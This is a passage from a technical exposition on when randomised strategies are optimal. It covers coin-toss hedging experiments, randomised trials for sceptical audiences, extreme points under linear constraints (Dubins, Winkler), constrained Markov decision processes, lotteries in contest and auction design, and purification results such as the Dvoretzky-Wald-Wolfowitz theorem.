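The explanation by ball colour alone raised the share choosing the coin to 67%, compared with 41% for the explanation by heads and tails alone. The videos contained no new facts about the bets, so many subjects had not understood the coin's consequences from the instructions. After both videos, subjects chose white much less often when they could have the coin, which suggests that some want to randomise but cannot commit to it on their own. The 23% who still chose white took a bet that was worse whichever ball came out. Earlier experiments, which Kuzmics and colleagues review, generally found that few people chose the coin and that the timing of the toss made no difference to them.

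Experimenters can also provide a hedge by accident. They often ask several questions and pay for one at random, which creates a lottery over the subject's answers. Baillon and colleagues (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects treated all the choices as a single problem. These subjects may appear indifferent to ambiguity because the random payment protects them from it.

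### Randomised experiments and sceptical audiences

*In Defense of Randomization* (Bonassi, Nishimura and Stern) illustrates Savage's remark about more than one person with a simple example. Two funding agencies can afford an experiment only if they share the cost, and each believes that a different one of two possible experiments is informative. After costs, each agency values the experiment it believes in at 0.26 and the other at −0.1. Neither experiment is acceptable to both agencies, but a fair coin toss between them is worth 0.08 to each. Each agency's expected payoff is affine in the probability of choosing the first experiment, but the smaller of the two expected payoffs is concave.

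Banerjee and colleagues develop this idea for an experimenter who has to convince an audience. The experimenter has a prior h₀, the audience members have priors in a set H, and the objective is

λ · (expected payoff under h₀) + (1 − λ) · (lowest expected payoff over H).

If λ = 1, the experimenter is a Bayesian and some fixed assignment of people to treatment is optimal. If every observation is valuable, that assignment is typically the only optimum, and it remains the only one when λ is slightly below 1.

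For smaller λ, randomisation is better in large samples. A fixed assignment reveals each person's outcome either with the treatment or without it. For every fixed assignment, some sceptic may believe that the decisive evidence is in the outcomes it does not reveal. Banerjee and colleagues assume that missing this evidence lowers the sceptic's expected payoff by at least ξ compared with knowing the better policy. With a fixed assignment, the objective then falls short of its ideal value by more than (1 − λ)ξ. With a standard randomised trial of N participants, it falls short by at most 1/√N under any prior. In their example ξ is ⅛, so with λ = ½ randomisation is certain to be better once N exceeds 256.

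Like Raiffa's, this guarantee holds only before the draw. A referee who reads the finished study knows who received the treatment and may believe that this assignment was uninformative. The referee has to judge the procedure instead of its result, just as Raiffa's bettor has to accept the coin.

Experimenters often redraw the assignment until the two groups look similar. Banerjee and colleagues show that choosing the best of K draws (with K at least 2) keeps the shortfall below 2√(ln K / N), so the shortfall stays small when the sample is large and the number of redraws is moderate. With 2ᴺ draws or more, however, the assignment is almost deterministic and the guarantee no longer holds.

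Randomisation can also protect against the people who carry out a study. Senn (2014), in *Fisher's game with the devil*, argues that even a Bayesian should accept it as necessary in some trials where blinding matters. Bonassi and colleagues consider a researcher who prefers to sample the more convenient of two patients, when convenience is related to the illness under study. A decision-maker who relies on the data has an expected payoff of 0.175 if the researcher chooses the patient and 0.25 if the patient is chosen at random. Naming one of the patients in advance would also give 0.25, so a single study does not need randomisation. But if an agency applies one published rule to many researchers, they may learn to exploit any predictable choice.

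## What if the strategy must satisfy constraints?

Until now, the decision-maker could use any behavioural strategy, but a budget or a quota rules some out. If the constraint is linear, the remaining set is still convex and, under mild conditions, compact, so an affine objective still reaches its maximum at an extreme point. However, the constraint can create new extreme points, and these may be randomised strategies.

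### A budget that holds on average

Suppose a project pays 1 and costs 1. The money comes from a separate budget, so the cost does not reduce the payoff, but the expected cost may not exceed ½. The decision-maker receives no signal and carries out the project with probability p, so the expected payoff and the expected cost both equal p. The feasible strategies form the interval from 0 to ½, whose extreme points are 0 and ½. The only optimum is p = ½, which means deciding by the toss of a fair coin, and its expected payoff is ½. The only nonrandomised strategy within the budget is to do nothing, which has payoff 0.

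After the coin toss, the decision-maker spends either 1 or nothing, so whether the toss is acceptable depends on what the limit of ½ applies to. An organisation with many such projects may only need to balance its accounts over all of them, in which case the toss is acceptable. If no single outcome may cost more than ½, the project is unavailable even with a coin toss. A rule that only forbids certain actions at certain signals creates no new extreme points, because the strategies that obey it form a face of the set of all behavioural strategies.

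Now let the decision-maker first observe a signal t, uniform on [0,1] and unrelated to the project. The rule "act when t > ½" has an expected cost of ½ and an expected payoff of ½, so it does as well as the coin. An atomless signal can replace the coin under any finite number of such budgets, because the decision-maker can divide the signals into events of any required probability. This works only if each budget limits the average cost over all signals. If the expected cost could not exceed ½ at any signal, the decision-maker would again need a fair coin at every signal.

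With two equally likely signals, a nonrandomised rule acts with overall probability 0, ½ or 1. Suppose the constraint limits this probability to ⅓, and let p and q be the probabilities of acting at the two signals. Then p + q ≤ ⅔, so the feasible pairs (p, q) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (⅔, 0) and (0, ⅔). The last two corners are optimal, with an expected payoff of ⅓, and each randomises at only one signal.

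### Dubins's theorem

Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a few linear constraints can create only a limited amount of randomisation.

*Theorem.* Let K be a convex set whose intersection with any line is closed and bounded, and let H be the set of points of K that satisfy m linear constraints. Then every extreme point of H is a weighted average of at most m + 1 extreme points of K.

The constraints can be equations or inequalities. *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022) illustrates the theorem with a plane that intersects a cube in a triangle. Each corner of the triangle lies on an edge of the cube, so it is a weighted average of the two ends of that edge. In the two-signal budget problem, (⅔, 0) likewise lies on the edge between "never act" and "act at signal 1".

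Henrion, Kružík and Weis (2026) give a short proof in *Extreme points and faces in the moment problem*. Let e be an extreme point of H, and let F be the smallest face of K that contains e.

For any point y of F, the segment from y to e can be extended slightly beyond e without leaving F. Otherwise e would belong to a smaller face.

*F has dimension at most m.* If its dimension were higher, all m constraint functions would be constant along some line through e in F. A small step along this line in either direction would stay in F and satisfy the same constraints, so e would be the midpoint of two different points of H. This is impossible because e is an extreme point of H.

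F is compact because it is finite-dimensional and every line meets K in a closed and bounded set. By the Minkowski–Carathéodory theorem, e is a weighted average of at most m + 1 extreme points of F, which are also extreme points of K.

The condition on lines is necessary. Henrion and colleagues give the example of the open interval (0,1) with the constraint x = ½. The constrained set is a single point, which is therefore extreme in that set, but it is not an average of extreme points of the open interval because the interval has none.

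For a decision problem, K is the set of all behavioural strategies. Suppose that the assumptions of the main theorem hold and that there are m limits on expected costs. Each cost must be measurable, be lower semicontinuous in the action and have an integrable bound. These conditions make the set of strategies that satisfy the limits compact. If at least one strategy satisfies all the limits, some optimal strategy is equivalent to a lottery over at most m + 1 nonrandomised rules. A rule in the lottery may exceed a limit that the lottery satisfies on average, as "carry out the project" does.

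With finitely many signals, we can also bound the number of signals at which the strategy randomises. The action probabilities must sum to 1 at each of the n signals, and there are m further constraints. A vertex of the set of strategies satisfying these constraints has at most n + m positive probabilities. Each signal has at least one, so at most m signals have more than one. With ten signals and two budget constraints, for instance, some optimal strategy randomises at no more than two signals.

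An average of m + 1 nonrandomised rules need not be an extreme point of the feasible set. If the only constraint on the unit square is p = ½, the feasible strategies form a vertical segment whose extreme points are its two ends. The centre of the square is an average of two opposite corners, but it is the midpoint of this segment and so is not an extreme point.

### Winkler's form for probability distributions

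If there is no signal, a strategy is simply a probability distribution over actions. For such sets, Gerhard Winkler gave an exact description of the extreme points in 1988. Let g₁, …, gₘ be measurable functions of the action, and suppose that the expected value of each must equal a given number. On a separable metric space of actions, a distribution that satisfies these equations is extreme exactly when it has two properties:

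1. It puts all its probability on k actions a₁, …, aₖ, with k at most m + 1.
2. The k lists of values (g₁(aⱼ), …, gₘ(aⱼ)) are affinely independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others with weights (possibly negative) that add up to 1.

For example, let the action be a number in [0,1] whose expected value must be 0.3. The extreme points of the set of allowed distributions are the point mass at 0.3 and the distributions on two actions, one below 0.3 and one above, with mean 0.3. If the payoff is a², the best distribution puts probability 0.3 on 1 and 0.7 on 0, for an expected payoff of 0.3, while always choosing 0.3 gives only 0.09. If the payoff is √a, always choosing 0.3 is best, so whether the constraint makes randomisation necessary depends on the payoff.

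The converse holds here because a distribution on finitely many actions is an average of point masses in only one way. It fails for the square, whose centre is the average of either pair of opposite corners. For inequalities, the two properties are still necessary but no longer sufficient. If the expected action must be at most 0.3, a distribution on 0 and 1 with average 0.2 has both properties but is not extreme, because the constraint does not bind.

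*Extreme points of sets of probability measures and φ-divergences* (2026) derives Winkler's result from a more general theorem. Its proof does not need the theorem from functional analysis that Winkler and, before him, Alan Karr used.

The extreme points are also enough for optimisation, even without compactness or continuity. Henrion and colleagues show that if the payoff is measurable and bounded above, it has the same least upper bound over the extreme points as over the whole constrained set. The constraints must require the expected values of measurable functions to lie in a closed convex set. Heinrich von Weizsäcker and Winkler had already proved this for a class that includes all distributions on the real line. The newer result covers any convex set of distributions that contains all the point masses. It does not ensure that an optimum exists.

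Winkler's form does not apply directly to joint distributions of signal and action, because their signal marginal must equal μ, which imposes infinitely many constraints when there is a continuum of signals. Dubins's theorem avoids this problem because K already consists of strategies with the right marginal.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Recall the machine that is either good or worn, with a discount factor of ½ and a worn machine at the start. Now suppose that the expected discounted number of repairs may not exceed 0.9. Four policies show the possibilities:

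| Policy for a worn machine | Discounted repairs | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 0 | 6 |
| Run in the first period, always repair afterwards | 0.6 | 7 |
| Repair with probability 9/14 each time | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Always repair | 1.2 | 8 |

The limit cuts the segment of possible occupation measures three quarters of the way along, and the new end point is optimal. The owner can also reach this point by tossing a biased coin once before the start to decide whether to always repair (probability ¾) or never repair (probability ¼).

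No nonrandomised plan earns more than 7, even if it uses the date and the whole history. A repair in the first period counts as 1, which exceeds the limit. Without one, the machine is still worn in the second period, and the later repairs add up to at most half of 1.2, which is 0.6. If the limit were 0.6, the second policy in the table would be optimal without randomising, whereas a policy that ignores the date would have to randomise, so memory can sometimes replace a random draw.

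In the linear programme for occupation measures, a vertex can have one more positive entry for each constraint on the strategy. So if there are m such constraints and the process can start in any state, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most m states.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the same bound for long-run average rewards and costs. The states and actions must be finite, and every deterministic policy must lead to a single group of states that the process keeps revisiting. When there is one constraint, the paper also finds an optimal policy of a round-robin type, which is nonrandomised but changes over time.

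*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends the discounted result to countably many states and compact sets of actions, with continuous transition probabilities and upper semicontinuous rewards. Some optimal stationary policy uses at most m more actions than a nonrandomised one. Such a policy may still require infinitely many random draws, because the process can keep returning to the same state. The paper therefore constructs another optimal policy that stops randomising after a fixed number of periods. Randomisation and dependence on time each add at most m actions in total.

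The bound on the number of rules in a lottery also holds for constrained Markov decision processes. In *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, González Hernández and Villarreal (2009) find an optimal policy that combines at most m + 1 deterministic ones, under mild conditions and for quite general state and action spaces. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) gives the corresponding result for processes whose state can change at any moment.

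These policies need no randomisation if the initial state and the transitions both have atomless distributions. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove that every policy then has a deterministic stationary counterpart with the same expected value of every reward, provided rewards are discounted and bounded. For atomless absorbing models, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau show that the extreme occupation measures under finitely many integral constraints are exactly those of deterministic stationary policies.

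### Several objectives and partial observation

A constrained problem is closely related to one with several objectives. If we count each cost as a negative payoff, a problem with one reward and m constraints has d = m + 1 payoffs. Each strategy then gives a list of d expected payoffs.

Main and Randour study these lists for partially observed Markov decision processes with countably many states, actions and observations. The decision-maker knows the initial state and remembers all past observations and actions. A payoff may be any measurable function of the complete play, such as a discounted sum or the indicator of an event. The main hypothesis is that the expected absolute value of each payoff is finite under every strategy. They then prove that:

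1. Every attainable list is a weighted average of the lists of at most d + 1 nonrandomised strategies.
2. For every attainable list, some lottery over at most d nonrandomised strategies does at least as well in every payoff.
3. Every extreme point of the set of attainable lists comes from a nonrandomised strategy.

By the second result, if a constrained problem has an optimal strategy, it has one that mixes at most m + 1 nonrandomised strategies. This is the same bound as in Dubins's theorem, but the result does not require compactness.

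One of their examples is a commuter who wants to reach work within 40 minutes and to keep the average journey short. Cycling takes 30 minutes. Each attempt to catch a train takes 5 minutes and succeeds with probability ¼, and the train ride takes another 5 minutes.

| Strategy | Probability of arriving on time | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying the train | 0.87 | 25.0 |
| Try twice, then cycle | 1 | 27.8 |
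| Toss a fair coin between these two | 0.93 | 26.4 |

No nonrandomised strategy arrives on time with probability above 0.9 and takes less than 27 minutes on average, but the coin achieves both.

The proof uses lexicographic comparisons, which rank lists by the first payoff and use later payoffs only to break ties. By Kuhn's theorem, any strategy is equivalent to a lottery over nonrandomised ones, so its list of payoffs is an average of theirs and cannot rank above all of them. If some attainable list were not a finite average of nonrandomised ones, one could choose a sequence of linear objectives under which the corresponding strategy ranked above every nonrandomised strategy, which contradicts the previous step. A single linear objective may not be enough, because the set of attainable lists may have extreme points that are not exposed.

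The integrability condition matters even with one payoff and no constraint. Suppose a player earns 1 for every period of waiting but receives the total only after stopping, and gets nothing if they never stop. Every nonrandomised strategy then has a finite payoff. But a lottery that assigns probability 1/2ʳ⁺¹ to waiting 2ʳ periods, for r = 0, 1, 2, …, has an infinite expected payoff because each term contributes ½. Main and Randour show that if expectations are always well defined but possibly infinite, finite lotteries can still approximate every strategy's list of expected payoffs, with arbitrarily large values approximating infinite ones.

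These results limit how much randomisation is needed, but not how much memory. The nonrandomised strategies in a lottery may have to depend on the whole history, whereas a memoryless strategy that randomises can sometimes do as well.

### Quotas and monotone rules

In economic design, many constraints come from people's incentives. For example, a seller of one good can only use rules under which the probability of sale never decreases as the buyer's valuation rises. If valuations form a continuum, this imposes infinitely many constraints, so Dubins's theorem gives no bound if we count them all. But as we have seen, the extreme points of the set of nondecreasing rules are nonrandomised, so we can take this set as K and count only further constraints.

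Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, applies this idea to contests with a continuum of candidates and a fixed quota of prizes. A candidate's chance of a prize must not fall as performance rises. Without the quota, the extreme rules award a prize to everyone above some threshold and to nobody below it. An extreme rule under the quota mixes at most two of these threshold rules. If it mixes two, candidates above the higher threshold win for certain, those between the thresholds enter a lottery, and the rest receive nothing.

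For example, suppose performance is uniform on [0,1] and there are prizes for half of the candidates. The designer wants to help weaker candidates and values a prize for someone with performance x at 1 − x. Giving the prizes to the better half is worth 1/8, while a lottery among all candidates is worth 1/4. Giving them to the weaker half would be worth 3/8, but that rule would not be monotone. The lottery is optimal. Performance can't replace it, even though performance is atomless, because any monotone rule without a lottery must give the prizes to the better half.

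This calculation takes the distribution of performance as given. Valvassori Bolgè considers candidates who choose their effort and a designer who wants to maximise total effort. He finds that if effort is observed with little or no noise, the best rule sets a threshold and draws lots among those above it. The lottery encourages candidates who would otherwise stay out to take part. With more noise, it is better to reward the best performers. Some institutions use lotteries. The Swiss National Science Foundation may draw lots among proposals at its funding line, and the University of Amsterdam chose an unweighted lottery for its 2026/27 medical places.

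### Why a seller of two goods may offer a lottery

With several goods, incentive constraints alone can make a lottery profitable. Suppose that a buyer values one good at 1 or 2 and another at 1 or 3, and that all four combinations are equally likely. The value of both goods together is the sum, and the buyer values a chance of a good at its expected value. If two offers are equally attractive, the buyer takes the more expensive one. The seller can ask 2 for the first good and 4 for both, or replace the first offer with a lottery that costs 2.5 and gives the first good for certain and the second with probability ½:

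| Values of the two goods | Payment without the lottery | Payment with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.625 |

Checking all menus without lotteries shows that none earns more than 2.5 on average.

To see why the lottery helps, suppose that the cheaper offer includes the second good with probability r and costs 2 + r. The buyer with values 2 and 1 is willing to pay this, so revenue rises with r. But buyers who would otherwise pay 4 for both goods must not prefer the cheaper offer. The buyer with values 2 and 3 would gain 2r from it, compared with 1 from buying both goods. The buyer with values 1 and 3 would gain 2r − 1, compared with 0. Each constraint requires r ≤ ½. If the cheaper offer included the whole second good, both goods would be available for 3, and nobody would pay 4.

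### Extreme mechanisms with one and several dimensions

In the two-good example, the seller's objective is linear and the optimum among these menus is at r = ½. Lahr and Niemeyer (2025), in *Extreme Points in Multi-Dimensional Screening*, examine how complicated the extreme points can be when both sides' utilities are linear in the allocation. If the private information has one dimension, the extreme points have a tractable description. With more dimensions, they are dense in a large set of mechanisms that Lahr and Niemeyer call exhaustive. A mechanism is exhaustive if the designer cannot rescale or shift its menu to make more of the limits on allocations bind while all those that already bind still do.

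They prove a stronger result for a seller of several goods. A mechanism is feasible if buyers are willing to join it and to report their values truthfully. Every feasible mechanism can be approximated arbitrarily closely by a feasible one that uniquely maximises revenue for some distribution of values. A seller who does not know the distribution can therefore rule out very few mechanisms in advance, and cannot rule out long menus of lotteries. The same framework also covers limits on the whole population, such as a capacity constraint. With k such limits, each extreme mechanism mixes at most k + 1 of the original extreme mechanisms.

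Even a seller with one good may benefit from offering lotteries if the value of the buyer's alternatives depends on the buyer's valuation. Let U(θ) be the gain of a buyer with valuation θ. Under truthful reporting, U is convex, and its slope is the probability of receiving the good. If every buyer gets 0 from walking away, an extreme U is flat up to some price and then has slope 1. Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, let the gain from walking away vary with θ, so U must stay above a given curve. An extreme U can then follow this curve or have straight segments with slopes strictly between 0 and 1, which correspond to lotteries. They show that a posted price can be suboptimal in this case.

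In auctions of a single good, by contrast, the seller doesn't need to randomise under the assumptions of *Reduced Forms* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2026). A reduced form gives each bidder's probability of winning given their own type, averaged over the types of the others. The paper assumes that types are independent numbers with continuous, positive densities and that a higher type never has a lower chance of winning. It proves that the extreme reduced forms are exactly those produced by score allocations, in which each bidder's type determines a score, the good goes to the bidder with the highest nonnegative score, and ties have probability zero. The types together determine who wins, but a bidder who knows only their own type may still face an uncertain result. With two bidders, types uniform on [0,1] and scores equal to types, a bidder of type 0.7 wins with probability 0.7,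 because that is the probability that the other bidder's type is lower.

Every other reduced form is a mixture of deterministic allocations in which honest reporting is best whatever the other bidders do. If revenue is linear or convex in the winning probabilities, some score allocation is optimal. With risk-averse bidders, revenue can rise with a bidder's chance of winning and then fall. Andreyanov and colleagues find that the seller may then do best by giving low types a chance strictly between 0 and 1 of receiving the good, even when they have the highest score.

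## When can randomisation be removed without changing any expected payoff?

A decision-maker with one objective can replace any behavioural strategy with a nonrandomised rule that does at least as well. With several objectives, a rule that does better on one may do worse on another. For example, a statistician may care about the risk in each of several states of the world. We then need a nonrandomised rule f that matches the given strategy δ on every objective:

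U₁(f) = U₁(δ), …, Uₘ(f) = Uₘ(δ).

Economists call such a rule a purification of δ. A purification may not exist if single signals have positive probability, as we saw with two equally likely signals and a limit of ⅓ on the probability of acting. The signal distribution is atomless if every event of positive probability can be split into two events of smaller positive probability. If the distribution is atomless, a purification exists for any finite number of payoffs. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved this for finitely many actions in *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures* (1951).

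### An event in place of a coin

Suppose the signal t is a number between 0 and 1. In one state of the world it is uniform, and in another it has density 2t, so high signals are more likely. Someone who tosses a fair coin at every signal takes action A with probability ½ in both states. The rule "A when t > ½" also has probability ½ in the uniform state, but ¾ in the other. The rule "A when t is between ¼ and ¾" works in both states, because the interval has length ½ and

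(¾)² − (¼)² = 9/16 − 1/16 = ½.

To replace a biased coin that gives A with probability c, we can use the interval from (1 − c)/2 to (1 + c)/2, which has probability c in both states.

If there is a third state with density 3t², the interval from ¼ to ¾ no longer works, since its probability there is only 0.41. But the intervals [0.146, 0.5] and [0.854, 1] together have probability ½ in all three states. (The rounded endpoints are (2 − √2)/4 and (2 + √2)/4.)

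*Theorem.* Let μ₁, …, μₚ be finite atomless measures on the set T of signals, and let δ be a behavioural strategy with n actions. Then T can be divided into disjoint events S₁, …, Sₙ such that, for every action j and every measure μₖ,

μₖ(Sⱼ) = ∫ δ(j | t) μₖ(dt).

The purification f takes action j at the signals in Sⱼ. The measures may take negative values, so the theorem covers payoffs as well as probabilities. Suppose the signal has an atomless distribution μ and action j has payoffs u₁(j, t), …, uₘ(j, t). For each payoff i and each action j, we include the measure B ↦ ∫_B uᵢ(j, t) μ(dt). If f matches δ on all these measures, it has the same expected payoffs as δ.

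### The proof

Let v(δ) be the list of the np integrals in the theorem, and let V be the set of all these lists as δ varies.

*V is compact and convex.* It is convex because an average of two strategies is a strategy. To prove compactness, Dvoretzky and colleagues take any sequence of strategies and extract a subsequence along which the relevant integrals converge, much as we did earlier with the functions Gₙ. They then use the Radon–Nikodym theorem, which represents one measure by a density with respect to another, to obtain a strategy whose integrals are these limits.

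*The extreme points of V come from nonrandomised rules.* Suppose δ randomises on a set of signals that is not null for at least one measure. Then there are two actions i and j, a number ε > 0 and an event Z with μₖ(Z) ≠ 0 for some k, such that δ gives both actions probability at least ε throughout Z. Moving ε from i to j on Z changes one entry of v(δ) by εμₖ(Z), and moving ε from j to i changes it by the opposite amount. So v(δ) is not extreme, because it is the midpoint of two different points of V.

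*Finitely many distributions are enough.* For each measure μₖ, the n integrals add up to μₖ(T), so the dimension of V is at most np − p. By the Minkowski–Carathéodory theorem, v(δ) is a weighted average of at most np − p + 1 extreme points. Averaging the corresponding nonrandomised rules with the same weights gives a behavioural strategy with the same integrals as δ. This strategy may randomise, but we can divide T into finitely many events on each of which its action probabilities c₁, …, cₙ are constant.

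*Lyapunov's theorem removes the remaining randomisation.* In 1940, Aleksei Lyapunov proved that if μ₁, …, μₚ are finite atomless measures, the lists (μ₁(S), …, μₚ(S)) for all events S form a compact convex set. Let Y be one of the events on which each action i has a constant probability cᵢ, and apply the theorem to the events contained in Y. The resulting set contains the lists for the empty event and for Y, so by convexity it also contains the point a fraction c₁ of the way from the first to the second. Some part of Y therefore has measure c₁μⱼ(Y) under every μⱼ. We assign action 1 to that part, assign action 2 to a share c₂/(1 − c₁) of the rest, and continue until every action has its share.

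For the densities 1 and 2t, Lyapunov's set is the lens between the parabolas y = x² and y = 2x − x², with the fair coin's point (½, ½) at its centre. An interval of length x that starts at s has probability x² + 2sx under the density 2t. As s moves from 0 to 1 − x, this probability takes every value from x² to 2x − x², and no event of length x has a probability outside this range.

Dai and Feinberg (2010), in *On Maximal Ranges of Vector Measures for Subsets*, sharpen the theorem for two measures. Suppose we prescribe a pair of measures for each of countably many actions. Events with these measures exist if and only if the pairs add up to (μ₁(T), μ₂(T)) and the sum of every finite group of pairs lies in Lyapunov's set.

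### Lyapunov's theorem from extreme points

In 1966 Joram Lindenstrauss published a short proof of Lyapunov's theorem that uses extreme points. The version below replaces an induction with a count of dimensions. Let g be any measurable function with values between 0 and 1, where we can read g(t) as the probability of A at signal t. Consider all such functions whose integrals under μ₁, …, μₚ equal those of g. This set is convex, and compact in the narrow topology, so by the Krein–Milman theorem it has an extreme point h.

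Suppose that h lies between ε and 1 − ε on an event Z that is not null for all the measures. Since there are no atoms, we can divide Z into p + 1 disjoint events Z₀, …, Zₚ, none of which is null for all the measures. Each has a list of p measures, and p + 1 such lists are always linearly dependent. So there are numbers c₀, …, cₚ, not all zero, with

c₀μₖ(Z₀) + … + cₚμₖ(Zₚ) = 0 for every k.

We can scale these numbers so that none exceeds ε in absolute value. Adding cᵢ to h on each Zᵢ leaves all the integrals unchanged, and so does subtracting it. But then h is the midpoint of two other functions in the set, which is impossible. So h equals 0 or 1 outside a null set, and the event where it equals 1 has the same measures as g. The lists for all such g form a compact convex set, so the lists for events do too.

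The same argument proves the theorem for n actions in one step, by shifting probability between two of them. So if the signal is atomless, a finite number of average budgets cannot create randomised extreme points, which they could do if the signal had atoms.

### Actions that stay unused

Dvoretzky and colleagues add that f can be chosen so that, at each signal, it takes only actions to which δ gives positive probability. To ensure this, we group together the signals at which δ gives positive probability to the same set of actions. There are at most 2ⁿ − 1 groups. We then apply the theorem to each group separately, allowing only the actions in that group's set.

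For example, if δ never prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy, neither does f. If δ uses only best actions at each signal, f does too. In a game, a player can therefore remove randomisation and still play a best reply.

### Statistical decisions without a coin

Dvoretzky and colleagues apply the theorem to a statistician who chooses among finitely many decisions. There are finitely many possible states, and the data have an atomless distribution in each. Every randomised decision rule then has a nonrandomised counterpart with the same risk in every state, so if a minimax rule exists, a nonrandomised minimax rule does too. A version for infinite measures covers rules whose risk is infinite in some states.

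The inspector in the earlier example minimises the larger risk by rejecting a machine with probability 1/11 when there is no alarm. Suppose the test time also varies, with the same atomless distribution whether the machine is sound or defective. The inspector can then reject after no alarm when the time is in the shortest eleventh of that distribution, without drawing a random number.

A purification has the same risks as the original strategy, even when the data would allow lower ones. Suppose an inspector sees only a reading t, which is uniform if the machine is sound and has density 2t if it is defective:

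| Rule | Risk if sound | Risk if defective |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reject when t is between ¼ and ¾ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reject when t > 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.382 |

The middle rule is a purification of the coin, but the last rule is the minimax rule.

Dvoretzky and colleagues also describe the statistical problem as a zero-sum game in which an opponent chooses the state. For example, a player who must guess a bit chosen by the opponent can guarantee a winning probability of ½ if they observe an atomless signal that is independent of the bit. They guess 1 when the signal falls in a fixed set of probability ½, and 0 otherwise. The opponent may know this rule but must not see the signal before choosing the bit.

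With infinitely many states, a purification may not exist. Suppose the signal is uniform on [0, θ], where θ can be any number in (0, 1]. To match a fair coin in every state, a nonrandomised strategy would have to play A on a set S of signals that fills half of [0, θ] for every θ. S would then fill half of every interval in [0, 1], and so half of every measurable subset, including S itself. This would give S length 0, but S must have length ½ because it fills half of [0, 1].

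Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2017), in *On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem*, consider a similar family of states in which the signal has a second component, uniform on [0,1] in every state and independent of the first. We can match the coin in every state by taking A when the second component exceeds ½. Their general condition is, roughly, that the signal remains atomless after we fix all the information that bears on the state. Under this condition, they show that some nonrandomised rule maximises the worst-case expected payoff, even with limits on worst-case expected costs. The payoffs and costs must satisfy conditions that ensure an optimum exists, and some randomised strategy must meet the limits.

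### More than finitely many actions

Balder (1985), in *Elimination of randomization in statistical decision theory reconsidered*, extended the statistical result to noncompact decision spaces. In the original result, the nonrandomised rules are essentially complete, meaning that for every decision rule some nonrandomised rule has no greater risk in any state. Balder derived the extension from an existence theorem for an allocation problem in economics.

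Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2006), in *On the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions*, showed that the result holds for arbitrary Borel decision sets and arbitrary measurable losses. *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023) uses this version to derive a lower bound on risk. It treats a randomised choice as a decision based on a signal in [0, J], with a separate uniform distribution on each unit interval, and replaces that decision with a nonrandomised one.

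With finitely many payoffs, Carathéodory's theorem gives a short way to reduce an infinite set of actions to a finite one. At each signal, the expected payoffs under δ form a list of m numbers, which is an average of the lists for single actions. By the theorem, a weighted average of at most m + 1 of those lists equals the same list. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak choose these actions and their weights measurably at each signal and then divide the signals among the m + 1 choices. The payoffs need not be continuous, and the available actions may depend on the signal.

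For example, let the signal t be uniform on [0,1], and let δ draw the action a uniformly from [0,1] at every signal. Consider the four payoffs a, a², at and a²t. We can match the expected values of a and a² at each signal with only two actions, ½ − 1/(2√3) ≈ 0.211 and ½ + 1/(2√3) ≈ 0.789, each with probability ½. To remove the remaining randomisation, we choose the lower action when t is between ¼ and ¾, and the higher action otherwise. This rule matches all four expected payoffs, which are ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅙. It does not match every payoff, since the expected value of a⁴ is 0.2 under δ but about 0.194 under the rule.

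### Eisele's counterexample

With infinitely many actions, f must match infinitely many payoffs to reproduce the whole distribution of actions. D. A. Edwards proved in 1987 that this is still possible for countably many actions if the signal is atomless. The shift argument helps to explain why, since moving probability between two actions changes only the probabilities of those two, and all the other constraints still hold.

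Eisele (1980), in *Direct Factorizations of Measures*, had already studied a more general problem, in which the outcome may depend on both the signal and the action. If the signal is atomless and there are countably many outcomes, the extreme points of the set of strategies that produce a given distribution of outcomes are exactly the nonrandomised strategies in that set. The same is true for any set of outcomes if the strategies only have to match finitely many expected payoffs.

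Neither result covers the distribution of an outcome with a continuous range. In Eisele's counterexample, the signal b is uniform on [0,1], and the only actions available at b are b/2 and (b + 1)/2. The resulting action must also be uniform on [0,1].

*The fair coin is the only feasible strategy.* Let p(b) be the probability of choosing b/2 at signal b. For 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1, the action lies between α/2 and β/2 only if the signal lies between α and β and the decision-maker chooses b/2, apart from single points of probability zero. Since the interval from α/2 to β/2 has length (β − α)/2, uniformity requires

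∫_α^β p(b) db = (β − α)/2.

This holds for every interval, so p(b) = ½ at almost every signal. Conversely, the fair coin is feasible. It spreads probability ½ evenly over the actions from 0 to ½ and the other ½ evenly over those from ½ to 1.

The set of feasible strategies therefore has only one point, up to changes on a set of signals with probability zero. A single point is always extreme, so this extreme point randomises at every signal even though the signal is atomless. Tossing the coin is optimal for any objective because no other strategy is feasible. Dubins's theorem gives no bound here, because requiring a uniform action imposes infinitely many constraints.

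### Signals with a coin to spare

Eisele's decision-maker could avoid the coin if the signal also contained something random and independent of b. Signal spaces that always have such a spare source of randomness are called saturated. Keisler and Sun (2009), in *Why Saturated Probability Spaces Are Necessary*, define them this way. Let x be a function of the signal, and let τ be a joint distribution of two variables, the first of which has the same distribution as x. An atomless signal space is saturated if, for every such x and τ, there is a second function y of the signal such that the pair (x, y) has distribution τ. All functions must be measurable, with values in complete separable metric spaces.

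The interval [0,1] with the uniform distribution is not saturated. Let x be the signal t, and let τ be the joint distribution of t and an independent fair coin toss. Saturation would require a function y of t such that (x, y) has distribution τ. Then y would be independent of t, so it would be constant almost surely and could not be distributed as a fair coin toss.

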